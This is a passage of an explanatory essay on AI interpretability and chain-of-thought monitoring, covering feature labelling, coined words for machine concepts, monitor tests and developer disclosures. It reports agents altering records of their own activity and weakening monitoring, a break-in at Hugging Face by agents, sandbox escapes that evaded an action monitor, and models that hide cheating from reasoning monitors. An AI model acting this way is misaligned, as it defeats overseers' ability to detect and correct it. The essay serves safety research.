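2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine of the total angle is (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, and its sine is (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 2 o'clock.
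3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and 60°. Two scores cos 0° = 1, while one and three each score cos 30° = 0.87.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers, which would score 0.998 with 113 numbers. The network therefore repeats the calculation with different multiples of the angles and adds up the scores. On the clock, making every angle five times as large gives one and three a score of −0.87, which cancels their earlier 0.87. The right answer now has a total of 2, and the next best has 1. The network uses five such multiples, called frequencies.

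Nanda and colleagues have strong evidence that this explanation is faithful. Their formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, and removing all frequencies except those five made it perform slightly better. Anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the explanation, though hardly anyone would add 5 and 9 this way.

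### Why the success is hard to repeat

Nanda and colleagues point out that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks. They think researchers will need to automate the work. Their task also had only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so they could check every one, which nobody can do for a language model.

They also had the right mathematical tool, the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. With it, they saw that the network used only a few frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition. When researchers applied the same transform to networks that multiply, all the frequencies seemed to matter, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this apparent complexity came from using the wrong transform.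 With a transform suited to multiplication, the pattern was simple, because the network was turning multiplication into addition.

The trick is to write each number as a power. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 from 2⁰ to 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, the network can add their exponents, 3 + 2 = 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, and the answer is 2. (Ordinary multiplication agrees, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2.)

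An algorithm can therefore look alien just because researchers are using the wrong tool. Mathematicians already had the right tool for modular multiplication, but they may not have one for an unfamiliar concept in a language model. An explanation of one network also may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings have produced different circuits even for modular addition.

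### English labels for machine features

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. People can't read through that many, so language models label them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard method. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another model uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the description scores well if the predictions are right.

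This method favours features that already have a name. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, instructs a model to reject features whose descriptions are vague or list unrelated meanings. This is a sensible way to remove junk, but it could also remove real concepts that English has no word for. A feature that responds to whales, bats and mice would seem to respond to unrelated animals if the reader had no concept of a mammal.

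Even an accurate label may provide little information about a particular feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that experts had written for 722 features in two small models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits. The labels supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features.

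Features can correctly share a label, because a model may represent the same concept in several layers. But the experts' notes show that some of the "plural nouns" features respond mainly in algebra or scientific writing, which the label omits. The usual score can't reveal this omission, since "plural nouns" may predict all of these features fairly well. McCann proposes also testing whether a label distinguishes a feature from its closest neighbours.

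In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to check AI-written explanations for 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each expert judged around 100 features by hand, and classifiers extended those judgements to the rest. They rated the explanations as good for 45% to 51% of the features. Another 43% to 46% of the features seemed to respond to passages with nothing in common. These percentages are rough, because the classifiers' labels agreed poorly with those that one of the researchers, with help from Claude, had given to a set of 233 features.

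The same set suggests that automatic scores are too high. A rule based on scores alone accepted the explanations for 58% of the features the researcher considered noise. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe tests in which features from language models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

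The "noise" may also include some real concepts. Kim and colleagues' categories did not include one for patterns that are coherent within the model but make no sense to people, so the experts would have had to call them noise. Nobody knows how common such patterns are. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. If Olah is right that concepts become more alien beyond human ability, the strongest models of 2026 may have more of these patterns.

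### Coining new words

Been Kim, who also worked on the grandmaster study, thinks people need new words for machine concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should name these concepts as chess players named forks and pins. A new word also helps people avoid assuming that a machine's concept matches their own. When OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron", but the machine's version of sentiment probably differs from ours.

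One objection is that people can describe a new concept using the words they have. The three researchers accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine. For example, nobody would have come up with "houseboat" if "house" took a paragraph to express.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's numbers until a request such as "give me a ___ answer" produces the intended kind of answer. In one test, a Gemma model rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for the kind it rated highly. They then asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, and Gemma refused to give one. This fits its ratings, because it often rated refusals lowest. But the effect on the ratings was small, with "extremely good"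 answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked Gemma 3 4B what its new words meant. To check the descriptions, they put each one into the prompt in place of the word and measured how far the answers moved towards the training examples. For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for a "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. One synonym that Gemma offered for this word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average to 15.8 sentences, so it closed

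(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) ≈ 65%

of the gap. "Lack" also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym, because people wouldn't take "lack" to mean "brief".

Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average. Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%, and the first synonym closed only 25%. So a model can often describe what it has learned, but it needs more than one word.

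All seven concepts were human ones, such as flattery or short answers. A harder test used something closer to a machine concept, namely answers that Gemini would be more likely to give than a reference answer. With the new word in the prompt, the model produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead. This shows that a model can learn a word for the concept, but the researchers didn't test whether people could learn it too.

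### Learning from a model that teaches

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), by Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, proposes a way for people to learn new concepts from a model. The model would converse with a person, track what the person understands and choose its explanations accordingly. A chess model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then set puzzles that build towards a new concept.

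The examples are hypothetical, and the method would be hard to test because each student's answers change the lesson, so two people rarely get the same one. The researchers suggest using language models as stand-in students and checking whether the lessons help with a practical task, such as finding a model's faults more quickly.

A more serious worry is that a lesson can be convincing and useful without being faithful. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, for example, would teach a student to add, but it doesn't describe how Claude adds. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that new words don't solve this problem. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful.

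Putting a description into the prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because this compares only behaviour. The description of a word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap and the word itself closed 103%, so even their effects differed. Changing the network directly can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which editing activations changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using before.

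In a stronger test, students would predict the model's behaviour in new cases where the lesson and a plausible alternative imply different behaviour. Been Kim and colleagues also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, since a deceptive model might struggle to keep its story consistent. But they acknowledge that teaching is poorly suited to high-stakes checks on models that may be deceptive. A model that knows what its student believes can also mislead that student more easily.

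### How much do researchers still hope to understand?

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that could reliably find problems even in very advanced models. He expected this within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also worried that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to catch up.

A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, that years of reverse-engineering work had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. They noted that Google DeepMind researchers had already deprioritized sparse autoencoders. The modular addition result is a clear exception, but its small scale helps explain why they doubt that the approach will work for large models.

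Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now runs DeepMind's interpretability team, has moved some way towards the critics' view. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he had become "a big convert to probes". In December, Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems on which it could measure progress. He recommends trying simple methods first, such as probing or reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those fail.

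For concepts that people already have, the evidence favours this approach. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of how well different methods control which language a model answers in. A simple method that compared average activations scored 84.5, and one based on a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3, although the two used different layers.

Discovering concepts that people don't have probably needs more open-ended research. Nanda's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows such research, but recommends a time limit and a practical test at the end. A commenter objected that the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to plan this way, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used.

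The two aims also offer different kinds of assurance. Olah's most ambitious hope, in 2023, was to show that a model would never deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation, which would require knowing that researchers had missed no relevant feature. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summarises the newer hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other methods to fill the gaps. That would help a great deal if the misses were random, because a concept missed in one check would probably show up in another. But if researchers miss a concept because they have no word for it, they will probably miss it every time.

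## How far can overseers rely on written reasoning?

Overseers can use written reasoning to catch some misbehaviour, but reasoning that looks innocent is weak evidence that a model is behaving well. Models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down, and they have become better at controlling what they write. The AI systems that do much of the reading of this reasoning also miss many flaws that are visible in the text.

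### The case for reading the reasoning

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, a group of 41 researchers that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that chains of thought offer a rare opportunity for safety. A monitor, usually another language model, would read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Developers could then block the response, replace it with a safer one or look into it further. The argument has three premises:

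1. Models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, because a long enough chain of dependent steps doesn't fit into a single run of the network. The most serious harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require that much planning.
2. People can follow what models write, because models first learn from human text.
3. The text reveals what the model intends. Developers mostly reward the final answer, so training doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

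The evidence for the third premise came from experiments in which misbehaving models wrote things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning. It isn't clear whether those models needed to write this down or just tended to. This matters because a tendency can change, for instance if a model works out that someone reads its reasoning or if training rewards it for being brief.

Korbak and colleagues don't claim that the premises guarantee safety. Even on a hard task, a model could write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, and some harmful actions need little reasoning.

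The argument also depends on the monitor recognising a problem when the text contains one. So oversight can fail in three ways: the text may leave out the real reason, people may be unable to read it, or the monitor may be unable to judge it.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing and why. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the term more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026) to include what a reader can learn from the model's actions and outputs.

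The most direct test gives a model opportunities to misbehave and compares three monitors: one sees only the model's actions, one sees only its reasoning, and one sees both. Suppose the actions-only monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful runs and the monitor that sees both catches 80, with the same number of false alarms. Reading the reasoning then raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls this gain "uplift".

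The tasks in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) would take a person between two minutes and four hours, and include looking up election results and identifying a molecule. Results also depend on what the monitor is allowed to do. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors did better when they also saw the model's reasoning about follow-up questions.

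A monitor that catches most harmful runs can still be impractical if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million runs, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be useful if the model can easily try again after each alarm.

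It takes fewer resources to have a language model grade reasoning that already exists. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the text's legibility and its coverage, meaning whether it includes the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. The scores describe how a model reasons by default and don't account for strategic behaviour. The paper advises against training models on them, since a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to oversee.

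### Do hard tasks still need written steps?

The first premise has weakened most clearly. After testing new models before release, AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the problems the best earlier model could solve.

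An independent test on a wider range of tasks gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long humans take on tasks that Astra completes 50% of the time without a chain of thought. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. (The paper gives AISI's figure for maths as 30 minutes rather than 40.) The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

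These results reduce the range of tasks for which overseers can assume that the important reasoning is in the text. They don't show that models can plan a long operation without writing. A student's 40 minutes on one maths problem are very different from several days of work on a computer network, where the model has to keep track of what it has found.

### Can people still read the text?

The second premise has held up better, despite some models' odd vocabulary. In a safety report that Davies and Bearman quote, Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models but that its reasoning is still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Davies and Bearman also describe a report on misaligned agents in which OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would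 have struggled with the originals.

Most of this evidence comes from the developers, and outsiders can't easily check it because developers rarely release the raw reasoning. They have some good reasons to withhold it. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

### Do the written steps reveal intent?

Hint experiments had already shown that models often leave out what changed their answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models mostly could not deliberately control what their reasoning showed. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra had substantially more control than its predecessors. Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no increase in Argon after allowing for the length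 of the reasoning.

According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's tests also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models would do this without being told to.

A model's ability to control its written reasoning is more worrying if the model also suspects that someone is reading it. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. This gives the monitor less to examine, though the agents weren't necessarily hiding anything.

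Reading the reasoning has still exposed serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning about this remained transparent. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. This supports the third premise, though the sample is biased because investigators are more likely to discover misbehaviour when the reasoning reveals it.

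Faithfulness doesn't always get worse as models improve. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models.

### Can the reader judge the reasoning?

Even if a model writes down all its reasoning in clear English, a monitor still has to notice what is wrong with it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Three frontier models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 questions. Physicists and AI models labelled the errors independently, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

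Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. The last group matters most for oversight because a model that sabotages a project or cheats on a test may also produce an output that looks fine, and a monitor can then catch it only by checking how the model produced that output.

Eight language models then acted as monitors. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they accepted. Guessing gives 0.5. Without an answer key, the monitors averaged 0.64, ranging from 0.53 for the weakest to 0.84 for Claude Fable 5. With the key, the average rose to 0.80.

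That looks like a large improvement in checking arguments. But a reader who ignored the argument entirely, and flagged a solution only when its answer disagreed with the key, would flag 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 sound ones:

(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 ≈ 0.89.

This beats every monitor that worked without the key, including Fable 5, even though it catches none of the 24 solutions in the group that matters most.

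The monitors seem to have used the key in much this way. Having it raised the share of solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points when the answer was wrong, but lowered it by 8 points when the answer was right and the reasoning was flawed (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). So there is no evidence that the key helped them find errors behind a right answer, even though the prompt had warned them that a correct answer doesn't make the reasoning sound.

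In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues left the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the monitors a false key. When the key agreed with a solution's wrong answer, the monitors' rate of flagging flawed solutions was 39 percentage points lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error on its own. Given the false key, monitors passed 55% of these solutions, compared with 1% when given a true key. Fable 5, a stronger model, was also misled, and its rate of flagging these solutions fell from 83% to 19%.

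The opposite manipulation also misled the monitors. When the key contradicted sound solutions, the share the monitors flagged rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags cited a particular step in the middle of the argument, even though those steps were correct. The monitors had apparently assumed the solution was wrong and then picked a step to fault, so a specific, confident objection from a monitor isn't good evidence that it has checked the work.

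These numbers don't apply directly to AI misbehaviour. The errors were honest ones, and the error undermined the main argument in only two of the 24 right-answer solutions. The others were mostly errors in side remarks, mistakes that the model later repaired, or slips that didn't affect the result. Spotting "Let's hack" is also much easier than spotting a bad step in theoretical physics, which even the physicists found hard. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on where it first went wrong.

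Sabotage of technical research could look much like a bad step in a physics solution. Developers who want to know how good their monitors are should test them without giving them the correct answer, because the monitors won't have it when a model is doing new work.

### How training preserves or erodes readable reasoning

Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text is the most direct way to undermine the third premise. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop cheating or only stop writing about it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training against a monitor can lead a model to keep cheating without writing about it.

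Developers can cause this accidentally. A grader that should see only the final answer may also see the reasoning. Even if it doesn't, the same weights produce both, so training answers to look good can change the reasoning as well. Rewards that don't match what developers want are another cause, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which also reports early progress in reducing the damage. Showing users the reasoning could also make it less reliable, because a company would then have legal and commercial reasons to make it look safe.

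Some rewards on the reasoning text may be worth using. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language made R1's reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance. Korbak and colleagues think that supervising the reasoning might make models reason in safer ways, and that developers could justify a small loss of monitorability if alignment improved dramatically. They don't have measurements of either effect.

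Rewarding a model for brief reasoning saves computing time, so not doing it costs money even if accuracy stays the same. But a model rewarded for brevity may skip steps a monitor needs. The evidence so far is mixed. Models trained to be brief still acknowledged biasing hints, but their reasoning mostly became less informative in other ways.

Moving reasoning out of text would remove the first premise. Small models still do somewhat worse at school maths when they reason this way than when they write out their steps, but this may not hold for larger models. Davies and Bearman say that no developer has confirmed using such a design in a frontier model, but that companies may have a competitive incentive to try.

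Written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor partly because of progress that developers would be very reluctant to give up. Models that predict text better in pretraining also reason better without writing out their steps. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and they expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. Korbak and colleagues suggest that when monitorability falls during training, developers might release an earlier version of the model instead. That would keep the reasoning readable but lose whatever the later training had added.

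### What developers publish

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things with each major model: access, legibility, faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and uplift. Access means letting qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning and check the relevant details of the model's design. Davies and Bearman chose the five from 21 candidates after scoring each for how informative and practical it was, and consulted about ten researchers on the scores.

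Developers would measure legibility by having a language model rate chains of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) and checking its ratings against people's. The score covers only whether someone could follow the text without help, so a false chain could still get a 4. Developers would report the average score for each type of task, using only tasks that the model being tested solved.

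An average readability score could hide the unreadable chains of reasoning, which matter most. The average is 3.6 if 90 chains score 4 and ten score 0, but also if 60 score 4 and 40 score 3. An overseer can read every chain in the second set but only nine in ten in the first. Publishing the share of very low scores would be an easy fix.

The three leading US developers already publish some of this information, as Davies and Bearman found in an audit up to mid-October 2026:

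| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Own measures | Own measures | A score like the proposed one |
| Faithfulness | Scores from a behavioural audit | Own tests | Separate research papers only |
| What monitors miss | Tests with models that try to avoid detection | Tests with and without such models | Several tests, including one on an internal codebase |
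| Uplift | Results with and without the reasoning | Results for actions, reasoning and both | Results for actions, reasoning and both |

The audit gives all three companies full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. The companies' numbers are hard to compare because their tests and definitions differ. Access to raw reasoning is also limited, although developers shared it with METR for a pilot risk assessment in early 2026.

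Developers can disclose a problem without fixing it. OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in Astra's model card, The Stack reported, but released the model anyway. Rival proposals would require more of developers. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues want them to report, with outside verification, how long a calculation their models can do without readable steps. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan want developers who move away from written reasoning to be required to show that monitorability hasn't suffered.

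### A tool worth protecting or a false comfort?

Supporters of protecting readable reasoning don't claim that it is reliable. In *Red Alert* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it imperfect but still objects to making models harder to monitor. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter argue that developers shouldn't make AI more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise. The break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 supports their case. OpenAI said that its system for monitoring reasoning wasn't running but would probably have caught the agents.

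Monitoring actions alone doesn't look like an adequate replacement for reading a model's reasoning. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网科技 reports, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Tools that read a model's activations could help, but they can miss concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

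Tomek Korbak, who has since worked at OpenAI, said after Astra's release that monitoring reasoning "has no good substitute now". In the system card, OpenAI describes a well-aligned model as the main protection and monitoring as a further layer. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes that passage and argues that the company is playing down how much monitorability it has lost.

Written reasoning can also give overseers false confidence, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledged. If a model can do the harmful part of its reasoning in its activations, a monitor will see only innocent text. People may then trust the model more than they would if there were nothing to read.

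These positions conflict less than they seem to. A written plan to cheat gives overseers good reason to investigate, even if most of the model's reasoning is unfaithful, but a lack of suspicious reasoning is much weaker evidence of safety, especially on a task the model could do without writing. Protecting readable reasoning therefore makes sense for finding problems, but a developer who wants to cite it as proof of safety needs additional evidence. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) would require tests showing that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. Since Astra, such tests have to cover problems that take a person half an hour or more.
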